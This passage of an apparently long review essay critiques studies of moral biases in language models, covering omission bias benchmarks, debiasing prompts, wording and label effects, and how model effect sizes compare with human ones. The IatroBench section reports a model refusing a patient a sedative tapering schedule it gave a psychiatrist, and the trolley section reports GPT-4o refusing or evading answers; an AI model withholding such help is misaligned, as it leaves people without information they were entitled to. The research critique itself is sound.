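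Chance also produces pairs of "no" answers. A model that flipped a coin for every question would answer "no" twice in 25% of scenarios, "yes" twice in another 25%, and consistently in the remaining half. Lee and colleagues conclude that "no model is entirely free from the bias", but a rate of "no" pairs above zero isn't enough to show that. The difference between the "no" and "yes" rates is a better measure, because coin flips add equally to both. By that measure, ten of the thirteen models lean towards inaction or "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly leans the other way, with 47 pairs of "yes" answers and 13 of "no". Grok 4.3 (32 "yes" pairs and 26 "no") and GPT-4o (19 and 13) also gave more "yes" pairs, but the differences are too small to show a lean either way.

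Some of the small models' answers depended very little on the stories. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to 72% of all the questions. Random answers with the same share of "no" would be consistent in about 40% of scenarios, and Llama's were consistent in 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to 59% of the questions and was consistent in 82% of scenarios, compared with 48% for random answers at that rate. A low consistency rate like Llama's suggests that a model's answers barely depend on which outcome they select, which is a different problem from answers that take the outcomes into account but favor the one that requires no act.

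There can also be good reasons to do nothing in both frames. The distinction between doing and allowing harm can excuse doing nothing in close cases, which the panel probably selected. The frames may also provide different evidence. If you have already scheduled a transfer to repay a debt, you presumably had reasons, and it makes sense to give that decision some weight. Likewise, the friend who is about to kill the deer may have judged that it can't recover.

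Lee and colleagues tested no people, so OMIT can't show that models exaggerate a human bias. Comparing OMIT's results with a human figure from another study wouldn't solve this, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios that divided a panel of personas, and people might also be inconsistent on these scenarios more often than on most others.

### Omissions that mean not stopping someone else

Many of OMIT's omission frames ask whether you will stop another person, and people may judge that differently from an ordinary omission. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, found a hint of this. They asked 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 to rate how permissible various acts and omissions were, which avoids "yes" and "no" answers. In one story, Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, which will temporarily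 deprive residents of it. In the omission version, a colleague is going to renovate the park and Noor does not stop them.

People and models were less accepting of harm that was avoidable or that served as a means to the goal, but neither clearly judged acts more harshly than omissions. The estimate for people showed acts rated slightly more permissible. Fränken and colleagues suggest that adding a second person to a story may change people's intuitions, compared with stories in which someone merely fails to interfere with nature. Their test covered only ten scenarios with mild harms, so it can't rule out an effect in other scenarios. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that people would show the usual omission bias on OMIT.

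Other researchers have avoided "yes" and "no" by using the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must either continue ahead or swerve. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave 6,500 of these dilemmas to several models in ten languages and had them reply "1" or "2". They found no preference for action or inaction in any model or language, similar to the human results.

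This is some evidence that a preference for inaction is not universal in models, but the format has problems. Vida and colleagues randomised which outcome came first, which prevents a habit of choosing "1" from creating a false preference. Such a habit would still dilute a real preference, though, and a model that always chose "1" would appear to have none. Oh and Demberg found that Llama 2 7B seemed to favour swerving with the original labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2". When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all its measured preferences reversed, and almost every valid answer was "(B)".

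### The CNI model applied to language models

In the workshop paper *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) tried to isolate inaction by applying the CNI model to Qwen-1.5-14B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. The CNI model's I parameter is meant to capture what Gawronski and Ng (2025), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, call a general preference for inaction. A value of 0.5 means no preference for either action or inaction.

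Wu and Deng used 12 stories based on real events, each in the four versions that the CNI model requires. The models had to say whether they accepted the act. Consequences hardly affected their answers (C was 0.05 or below in all three models), so the table averages over the consequences.

| Model | Accepts act when the norm forbids it | Accepts act when the norm requires it | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
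| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 67% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 83% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Two of the models seem to lean strongly towards inaction and the third towards action. DeepSeek-R1's I fell further, to 0.11, when Wu and Deng told it that others would see its decision.

As in OMIT, however, accepting the act always meant answering "yes". The four versions reverse the norm and the consequences but not the answer word, so any tendency to answer "no" raises the I parameter. A model that ignored the stories and said "yes" 20% of the time would score zero on C and N and 0.8 on I.

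Baron and Goodwin's objection to the CNI model applies especially strongly to Qwen's results. A respondent could always obey rules against harmful acts, give no weight to rules that require intervention, and flip a coin when no prohibition applies. This respondent would accept 0% of forbidden acts and 50% of required ones, exactly like Qwen, and so would get an I of 1.00 despite having no general preference for inaction. Qwen's answers could therefore reflect either a reluctance to act or a strict rule against doing harm.

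Wu and Deng's confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. They ran every dilemma ten times at a temperature of zero, and nearly all the acceptance rates are whole twelfths, as they would be if each of the 12 stories got the same answer every time. The repeats therefore added almost no information. For Qwen, the printed intervals for N and I don't contain their estimates and seem to have been swapped, though the estimates themselves match the acceptance rates.

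### Omissions in free-text medical answers

*IatroBench* (Gringras, April 2026) removes the answer word by scoring free text. It presents 60 medical scenarios in which good advice conflicts with a model's likely safety training, and scores each reply separately for harmful content and harmful omissions. In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose.

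Claude Opus refused to give a patient a schedule in all five graded replies, but gave a psychiatrist one all five times. Across five models, replies scored 0.38 points higher for harmful omissions, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the question came from a patient. When a second model judged the replies, the gap was 0.22 points. The two versions of each question also differed in tone and clinical detail, so the gap can't be attributed to the asker's profession alone.

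Opus withheld information, but this isn't omission bias as Lee and colleagues define it, because Opus didn't advise the patient to do nothing. It warned against stopping the medication suddenly and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. The scenarios also don't vary which outcome is the default, so they can't show whether a model would favour whichever outcome requires no action.

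Scoring free-text replies also makes the results depend on the grader. Among the replies that both graders scored, Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol, flagged harmful omissions in 551. Gemini 3 Flash flagged none in 477 of those 551 (87%). Gringras traces much of the disagreement to the scoring rules, which limit the penalty for a refusal that refers the patient to useful help.

### Four prompts meant to reduce the bias

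Lee and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would make their eight main models more consistent. In the baseline, a model could reply only "yes" or "no". The other prompts let it write something first:

- Step-by-step reasoning: the model thinks the problem through before answering.
- Principle first: the model states its moral position in one sentence, without "yes", "no" or the action verb from the question, and then applies it.
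- Arguing the opposite: the model gives a tentative answer, makes the best case against it and answers again.
- Reversed default: the model gives a tentative answer, imagines the same situation with the default reversed, judges that version afresh and then answers the original question.

| Prompt | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
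| Step-by-step reasoning | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Arguing the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Reversed default | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Measured only by pairs of "no" answers, step-by-step reasoning cut the bias by more than half, a fall of 16 points. But only about half of that fall came from answers becoming consistent. The rest came from pairs of "no" answers becoming pairs of "yes" answers, which are just as contradictory. In such a pair, the model would tell a user to cancel an operation that was already scheduled but to book the same operation if it wasn't, so its advice would still depend on whether the operation was scheduled.

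The omission bias rate can be misleading by itself, because it can fall while a model's answers become less reliable. Stating a principle first reduced Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 11.0% to 1.4%, but its pairs of "yes" answers rose from 4.6% to 19.4%, and its consistent answers fell from 84.4% to 79.2%.

The averages also hide the opposite problem in one model. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" twice in 49% of scenarios at baseline and in 90% when it had to state a principle first. Without this model, the principle prompt would have produced more consistent answers on average than step-by-step reasoning (76% against 74%). The answer format may be the cause. The principle and reversed-default prompts told models to finish with a line in the form "Answer 1: yes|no", while the other prompts showed the two possible answers on separate lines. Llama 3.1 8B had its two highest rates of "no" under those first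 two prompts, including 96% with the reversed default. The other seven models didn't all react this way, so the format can't explain the results in general.

The reversed-default prompt is the most surprising failure, because it asks models to make the comparison that should expose the inconsistency. With this prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's omission bias rate rose to 68.3% from 6.3%, the lowest in the main test. Lee and colleagues think the order of the steps caused this. Both of the prompts that made the bias worse ask for a tentative answer first, and a model that starts with a cautious "no" may use the later steps to justify it. This is plausible, but the prompts also differ in other ways. A fairer test would change only whether the prompt asks for a tentative answer.

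They also suggest that step-by-step reasoning works because models start to reason from moral principles. In one scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients. At baseline, Llama 3.1 70B answered "no" both to reporting the colleague and to withdrawing a report that was about to go in. When it reasoned first, it weighed the patients' need for the medicine in both versions of the question. It then declined to report the colleague and chose to withdraw the report, so both answers protected the patients' supply.

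An audit of the reasoning supports only part of this explanation. Of 517 cases in which a model had said "no" twice at baseline, 270 became consistent with step-by-step reasoning, 174 stayed the same and 73 became "yes" twice. The reasoning mentioned a principle, duty or ethical theory in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that became "yes" twice and 45% of those that stayed the same. Mentioning principles was therefore associated with a change of answer, whether or not the new answers were consistent.

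None of these results show which bias a prompt reduced. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), prompts meant to counter biases made three models much less likely to pick whichever option came first, but slightly lowered their accuracy on tasks involving errors of judgment, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. *CogBias* did not test moral omission. If omission bias behaves like the other errors of judgment, though, a prompt could weaken a model's bias toward the word "no" without changing its preference for inaction.

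Adding just one question per frame to OMIT, as in the four-question deer example, would make "yes" mean inaction in half of the questions. Each model would then answer 872 questions instead of 436. Running the same prompts on all four versions would show whether any prompt makes a model more willing to act, or only less inclined to say "no".

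## Rewordings and changes of viewpoint that alter models' moral judgments

Some models' moral judgments shifted when researchers made small changes to the wording, such as renaming the options or retelling a story in the third person. These changes are much less noticeable than reversing a default or asking the opposite question. Whether a shift is an error depends on what the researcher changed.

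Formatting changes alter only labels, punctuation or layout. No moral theory could justify a different judgment on that basis, so any shift larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt is an error.

Changing a moral judgment when a scenario is reworded is an error only if the two versions are equivalent. "Saving five people" and "killing one person" can describe the same pull of a lever, and anyone who approves of it under one description and condemns it under the other must be wrong in one of the two cases. But a new description can also add information. If a story is about "you" instead of "John", for example, readers may fill in their own motives and abilities.

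A researcher can also change the question itself. "Is it permissible?", "Should I do it?" and "What would you do?" differ in meaning, so different answers to them can all be correct.

### Wording and order in people's judgments

The best-known rewording comes from a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72% favoured the programme that would certainly save 200. When they gave the number of deaths, only 22% favoured the same programme, under which 400 would die.

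Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested dilemmas in which one group or another had to die. Participants' choices depended strongly on whether the wording referred to killing or saving, although the outcomes were identical. The order of the dilemmas mattered in one series but had no major effect in two others.

According to *Moral judgment reloaded*, which presents a set of dilemmas for research, people lean towards inaction when they read "kill" and towards action when they read "save". A question that mentions killing could therefore produce what looks like omission bias. The questions in that set use other verbs instead, such as "throw" and "keep".

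McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments (49,564 participants) that compared positive and negative descriptions. When different people read each version, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the journals, and adjusting for this cut the estimate to 0.22. For a dilemma that would otherwise split people evenly, the two estimates correspond to gaps of roughly 20 and 9 percentage points.

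These averages are weak evidence about trolley cases, because 207 of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues classified by scenario came from the disease problem or a close variant of it.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed studies of other moral dilemmas, most of which tested the effect of order, and found an average gap of about 20 points when the effect was significant. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants found it acceptable to divert the trolley if they judged that case first, compared with 78% if they had already judged Footbridge. Opinions about Footbridge hardly changed with the order (46% and 48%).

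The order in which people see an act and the matching omission can even change how many of them show an omission bias. In one of Haidt and Baron's tests, 80% of participants thought the act was worse when the omission came first, but only 50% did when the act came first. Order also affected respondents with a doctorate in ethics. In a dilemma used by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 38% of them judged the act and the omission morally equal when the act came first, compared with 17% when the omission came first.

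Reading the dilemma in a foreign language has a smaller effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 46 samples and found that it makes people lean slightly more towards the cost-benefit option (g = 0.23, on nearly the same scale as d).

Demaree-Cotton argues that when two wordings produce a 20-point gap, a given person has an 80% chance of making the same judgment under either one, which may be reliable enough for us to trust such judgments provisionally. But people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in that gap, so more than 20% may have switched.

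Pooling groups can hide opposite effects of wording, as an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich shows. Participants judged whether someone was morally obliged to shoot one person to save others. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said the person was obliged to shoot when the scenario said "you", and 53% when it said "Jim". Among philosophers the effect was reversed, at 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". A sample with equal numbers from each group would have shown a gap of less than 4 points between the two wordings.

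Researchers can avoid this problem with models by giving both versions of every dilemma to the same model and counting how often its answer changes. But these reversal rates aren't comparable with the human gaps, because they include random variation. A model that picks one option 80% of the time will give different answers in 32% of repeated pairs with an identical prompt.

### New labels on the same options

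Oh and Demberg set out to replicate an experiment in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. Takemoto had concluded that most of the models shared some human priorities, such as saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but made more uncompromising decisions than people did. Llama 2 7B tended to choose "(B)" once that label replaced "Case 2", and this exposed a flaw in Takemoto's method.

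Takemoto's program distributed the options unevenly between the two labels, so a model that always outputs "(B)" appeared to have strong preferences when it should have appeared to have none. For instance, the option that spared more people had the same label about 75% of the time. When the two cases differed in whether the car swerved, swerving always had one label and continuing ahead the other. A model that repeated a single label regardless of the story could therefore have seemed to have an extreme preference for action or for inaction.

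Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested more models. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. GPT-4 and other large models had fairly consistent preferences, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. It was hard to say whether the models preferred swerving or continuing ahead, or saving fit people or unfit ones. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments, including the claim that they resemble human judgments, can't be upheld.

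They then changed the prompt in 15 ways that shouldn't matter. The table shows how often four models changed their choice after two of these changes, and how often they made the same choice under all 16 prompts.

| Model | Changed with "(A)" and "(B)" | Changed when bars separated the sections | Same choice under all 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 12% | 0.01% |
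| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 11% | 12.6% |

Some of these changes were probably random, since the temperature was 0.6. Oh and Demberg give no reversal rate for an unchanged prompt, so how many is unknown. But chance is unlikely to explain why the new letters changed Llama 3.1 70B's choices almost twice as often as the bars did.

A model that seems to react to an option's label may also be reacting to its position. Mistral 7B changed its choice in 10% of dilemmas when only the labels were swapped, and in 78% when only the stories were. Oh and Demberg interpret this as a preference for a particular label, but such a preference would have changed the choice in both tests. A model that always chose the first story would have changed its choice only when the stories were swapped.

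To check whether the models understood the task, Oh and Demberg wrote versions in which one option killed the pedestrians and the other spared everyone. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare everyone 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letter labels. Llama 2 7B did so 90% and 51% of the time, so with letter labels it did no better than guessing, even when one option was obviously right.

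Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models can follow the instructions but can't reason about moral dilemmas. Their results for Llama 3.1 70B suggest a milder conclusion. For dilemmas that differed in only one respect, they compared the model's answers to three prompts at a time and counted a reversal unless all three agreed. Coin flips would produce reversals 75% of the time. The model's rate was 16% when the choice was between people and pets, 22% between more and fewer lives, and 70% between men and women. Many people would say that a car should have no preference between men and women, and a model with no preference would have to pick arbitrarily.

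In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in twelve older models. The average consistency score was 84.8% when one option was clearly right and 60.7% when neither was. They also showed that the score depends heavily on how researchers rearrange the options. A model that always answers "B" will look perfectly consistent if each option keeps its letter when it moves, but completely inconsistent if the options swap letters. Llama 2 13B's score differed by almost 80 percentage points between the two tests.

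### Retelling everyday conflicts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum also used by Cheung and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Two other versions changed what the paper calls the point of view. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, and could also decline to give a verdict.

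The table shows how often the models' verdicts changed. The "repeated prompt" column gives the share of posts for which three runs of the original prompt did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Repeated prompt | Surface edits | New point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
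| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than chance, but their comparison is uneven. Three runs on the original post are more likely to disagree among themselves than one new verdict is to differ from their majority. By chance alone, the new verdict would differ in roughly 3% to 6% of posts, about a third to two-thirds of the rate in the first column. The surface edits therefore probably had a small effect beyond chance.

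Irrelevant material may affect models' moral judgments more if it is emotional. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested 60 distractors from psychologists' collections of emotional stories and images. Models were less likely to choose helpful behaviour with negative distractors than with neutral ones, and more likely to with positive ones. The paper likens this to trends in people, but the human evidence is disputed. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which found that incidental influences such as bad smells affect moral judgment less than many psychologists claim.

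Changing the point of view had a much larger effect than the surface edits. It also had more than twice the effect of cues meant to persuade, such as a claim that friends took the narrator's side (10.8% for all such cues). The change shifted verdicts from blaming one party towards blaming both or neither.

However, "point of view" is a misleading name for part of this result, because one of the two new versions kept the first person of the original forum posts. That version removed the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Much of the effect may therefore come from dropping the forum's style or from the new question. The new question differs slightly from the forum's, since someone can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an "asshole".

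The third-person version could also lose details. In one example, an ex-boyfriend who gave the narrator a chair became a "partner" of unstated sex. Two people checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even faithful rewrites can subtly change how responsible or distant someone seems. So some of the reversals may have been reasonable.

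Across all the rewritten posts, 58% of the reversals changed whether the model blamed the narrator. Models were most likely to change their verdict on posts where repeated runs of the original prompt had given varying answers. This fits Huang's account, in which a firm stance hides the effect of wording.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left some posts unchanged and altered only the instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt (a separate message that sets up the conversation) changed 22.5%. They conclude that instructions affect verdicts more than any rewriting of the story. But they chose the posts for this test so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and that verdict was the most stable. The test sample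 therefore had a larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily, which would have raised its rates whatever they had altered.

When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Overall, 55% of verdicts differed from those given under the usual instructions. Some of that difference may come from how the free-text replies were classified, since two human readers agreed on the category for only 66% of a sample. Sympathy in one setting and judgment in the other aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a person who tells a chatbot about a quarrel is asking for something different from a researcher who demands a verdict on it.

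### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) reworded a trolley prompt from Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had reported that a reasoning model, o1-mini, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. The original prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a "yes" or "no" and the number of deaths. Himmelreich tested this prompt and three variants on four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. One variant listed "no" before "yes", another described the dilemma in full instead of naming it, and the third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Each model answered each version 100 times, and Himmelreich did the same for Footbridge. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

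| Dilemma and model | Original | "No" first | Described in full | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
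| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 14% of runs and "no" in 17%. In the other 69%, it refused or gave no clear answer. The new wording raised the share of "yes" answers to 99%, mostly by replacing non-answers rather than "no" answers.

Himmelreich attributes the non-answers to the request for advice, "Should I?", which may trigger the model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fully described version also asked "Should I?" and got "yes" 100% of the time. The non-answers seem to have occurred only when the prompt both asked for advice and named the dilemma without describing it.

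A respondent can consistently answer "no" to "Should I?" and "yes" to "Is it permissible?", because many permissible acts are not ones you should do. The opposite pair of answers is a contradiction, because anything you should do must be permissible. A consistent respondent will therefore say "yes" to the permissibility question at least as often. All four models did so in both dilemmas, so the difference between the first and last columns is no evidence of inconsistency.

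People also distinguish between these questions. When Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello presented the trolley case first, 94% of participants thought diverting the trolley was acceptable but only 34% thought it was obligatory. For pushing the man in Footbridge, the figures were 46% and 3%. "Obligatory" is stronger than "should", so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that a change in the question's meaning can shift answers by a very large amount. GPT-4o mini's rise from 7% to 92% in Footbridge might be an extreme case of the same distinction, or it might be an accident of wording, since in the trolley dilemma the model answered "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

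Smaller changes in wording can matter too. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave people 15 stories and found them more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". But researchers have often treated such terms as synonyms. *It's not right but it's permitted* tested that assumption with seven terms and 660 participants.

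The difference between the questions also undermines the label "utilitarian". Himmelreich counts every "yes" as a utilitarian answer and concludes that all four models agree on the trolley dilemma once the prompt no longer interferes with their answers. But standard utilitarianism requires the act with the best consequences, so in this dilemma it makes diverting the trolley a duty. Someone who considers diverting it permissible but optional is not a utilitarian, and many people who believe in moral rules hold that view. A "yes" to the question about permissibility is therefore consistent with both positions.

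Describing the dilemma in full is a weaker reason for a model to change its answer, because the question and the facts stay the same if the model already recognises the dilemma by name. Yet with the full description, o3-mini's "yes" answers in Footbridge rose from 2% to 71%. Most of its replies to the original prompt were refusals, but "no" outnumbered "yes" 12 to 2 among the few clear answers. The description therefore seems to have changed the model's verdict as well as its willingness to give one.

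The question "What would you do?" is even further from a moral judgment, because people can admit that they wouldn't do what they believe they should. Demaree-Cotton left out the experiments by Petrinovich and O'Neill partly because choosing an action is not the same as evaluating it. In studies of models, Cheung and colleagues mostly asked what the model would do or advise, while Huang asked what it approved of, so their results could differ without a model contradicting itself.

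Even an identical question can get different answers on different days. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the same version of the model did so in 14% of 100 runs, a drop too large to be chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model. All four wordings in the table were run on the later date, so this change can't explain why the results differ between wordings.

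## Human findings that models reproduce in direction but not in size

Cheung and colleagues report that language models show a stronger omission bias than people do. How surprising this is depends on how often models exaggerate other human findings. If most published effects are two or three times as large in models as in people, a larger omission bias needs no special explanation.

### How often models reproduce published results

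Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, meaning the difference one experimental change makes on its own. They reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. They did worse on studies of race, gender and ethics, so the overall rates may overstate how well models reproduce human moral judgments.

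The models' effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones on the Fisher z scale, a transformation of the correlation. At that ratio, a human correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a model correlation of 0.38 to 0.54. An earlier version of the paper, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, tested GPT-4 alone on 154 experiments. Only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original study's effect size.

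The models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of cases where the original study had found none. They reproduced the effects that the originals did find about as often, so a significant result in a model is very weak evidence that people would show the effect. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real difference. Cui and colleagues also suggest that the models' answers contain less noise, which makes small differences easier to detect.

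Research on media effects shows a similar pattern. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). Interactions are also harder to replicate in people, partly because testing for them requires larger samples.

### How a narrower spread enlarges an effect

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so the same difference gives a larger d when answers vary less. Suppose a new wording moves the average answer by 0.5 on a seven-point scale, both for people and for a model. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.0, their d is 0.25, which psychologists usually call small. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, its d is 1.0, which they usually call large.

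Significance tests depend on the spread in the same way. With 50 answers to each version, the test statistic t equals 5d and must reach about 2 to be significant. A shift of 0.2 points would give a t of 0.5 with the human spread and 2.0 with the model's. The same shift would therefore be significant in the model but not in people, which may explain some of the extra effects that Cui and colleagues found.

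Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B. In most of them, the models' answers varied less than people's, even though the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 to increase variety. The exception was a study of how people interpret rules, where the spread was nearly the same (1.36 in models and 1.58 in people).

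One of the eight studies concerned hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a risky act more harshly after learning that it ended badly. The largest effect in people was d = 0.83, while the effects in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The models' ratings varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.88 compared with 1.62 in people, and this alone would nearly double d. That leaves much of the gap unexplained, so the outcome probably also shifted the models' average ratings more than people's.

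*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share people's tendency to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same accident. Its results allow a direct comparison between raw shifts and d. The models' answers date from 2023.

Chu and colleagues wrote a story for the study in which a vehicle swerves to avoid another car, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. Half of the 259 Chinese participants read about a human driver and the rest about a fully automated vehicle. An older story is about a fatal crash in a partly automated car, and the human responses to it come from an earlier experiment. The table shows how many more points, on a ten-point scale, respondents gave the machine (with its manufacturer) than the human driver, with Cohen's d in brackets.

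| Judgment | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story, blame | 1.49 (0.59) | 1.03 (1.31) | 2.92 (3.05) |
| New story, causal responsibility | 0.74 (0.30) | 0.72 (0.59) | 1.44 (1.13) |
| Older story, causal responsibility | 0.68 (0.36) | No reliable shift (0.10) | 0.41 (0.75) |

For blame in the new story, GPT-3.5's d is more than twice the human d, although its ratings moved about a third less than people's. For causal responsibility, its ratings moved almost exactly as far as people's, but its d is again about double. GPT-4 did exaggerate both judgments in the new story, with ratings that moved about twice as far as people's, but its d overstates the difference because it is four or five times the human d.

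In the older story, GPT-4's ratings shifted more than people's did on blame (0.71 points against 0.50) but less on causal responsibility. Its average rating of the human driver's causal responsibility was already 9.32 out of 10, so it could rise by at most 0.68 points. Ratings near the top of a scale also tend to vary less, so this ceiling can reduce the raw shift while increasing d.

### Answers with almost no spread

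*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), an early attempt to replicate many studies on a model, encountered the extreme case. It used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments on people, and ran each about 1,000 times on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003.

Park and colleagues could not analyse six of the studies, including the comparison of Trolley with Footbridge, because nearly every run gave the same answer to a central question. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions on which people disagree as if there were one right answer. Reversing the order of the options could still change a nearly uniform answer. The model described itself as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original order, but as liberal in 99.3%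 with the order reversed.

The model reproduced the original results of three of the eight studies that could be analysed. Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the same eight in people.

This way of counting successes can be misleading. In one study, reading about "consumers" rather than "individuals" made people trust others less to save water. The effect was 0.12 in Many Labs 2 and 0.11 in the model, but the model's result counts as a failure because its confidence interval just included zero. Another study tested the less-is-better effect, in which people consider an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. The model's result counts as a success, although its effect was 9.25, compared with 0.78 in people.

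Researchers can make a model's answers more varied by giving it a different persona in each run. In 2026, Wong and Maier reported a pilot replication of Many Labs 2 studies on several commercial and open models in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*. Without personas, the models matched the human result in direction and significance in 7.7% of studies. With personas that included demographic details and personality traits, they did so in 37.5%. These percentages would correspond to 1 of 13 studies and 6 of 16, so the rates are very uncertain.

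The personas multiplied the average variance of the answers by 2.4, which would raise the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.5. As a result, d would fall by about a third even if the raw shift stayed the same. The size of a model's bias, measured by d, therefore depends partly on how much variety the researchers put into the prompts.

### Choices near 0% or 100%

When there are two options to choose between, researchers can compare percentages instead of dividing by the spread, but percentages also have limits. In one story that Almeida and colleagues used, a company chairman starts a profitable programme without caring that it will also affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had done so intentionally, compared with 23% when it helped. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered "intentionally" 100% of the time when the programme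 harmed the environment and 0% of the time when it helped.

The difference was 59 points in people (82% versus 23%) and 100 points in the models (100% versus 0%). A respondent who always gave the majority's answer would also produce 100% and 0%, so the models could show this larger difference without being more sensitive to harm than any individual person.

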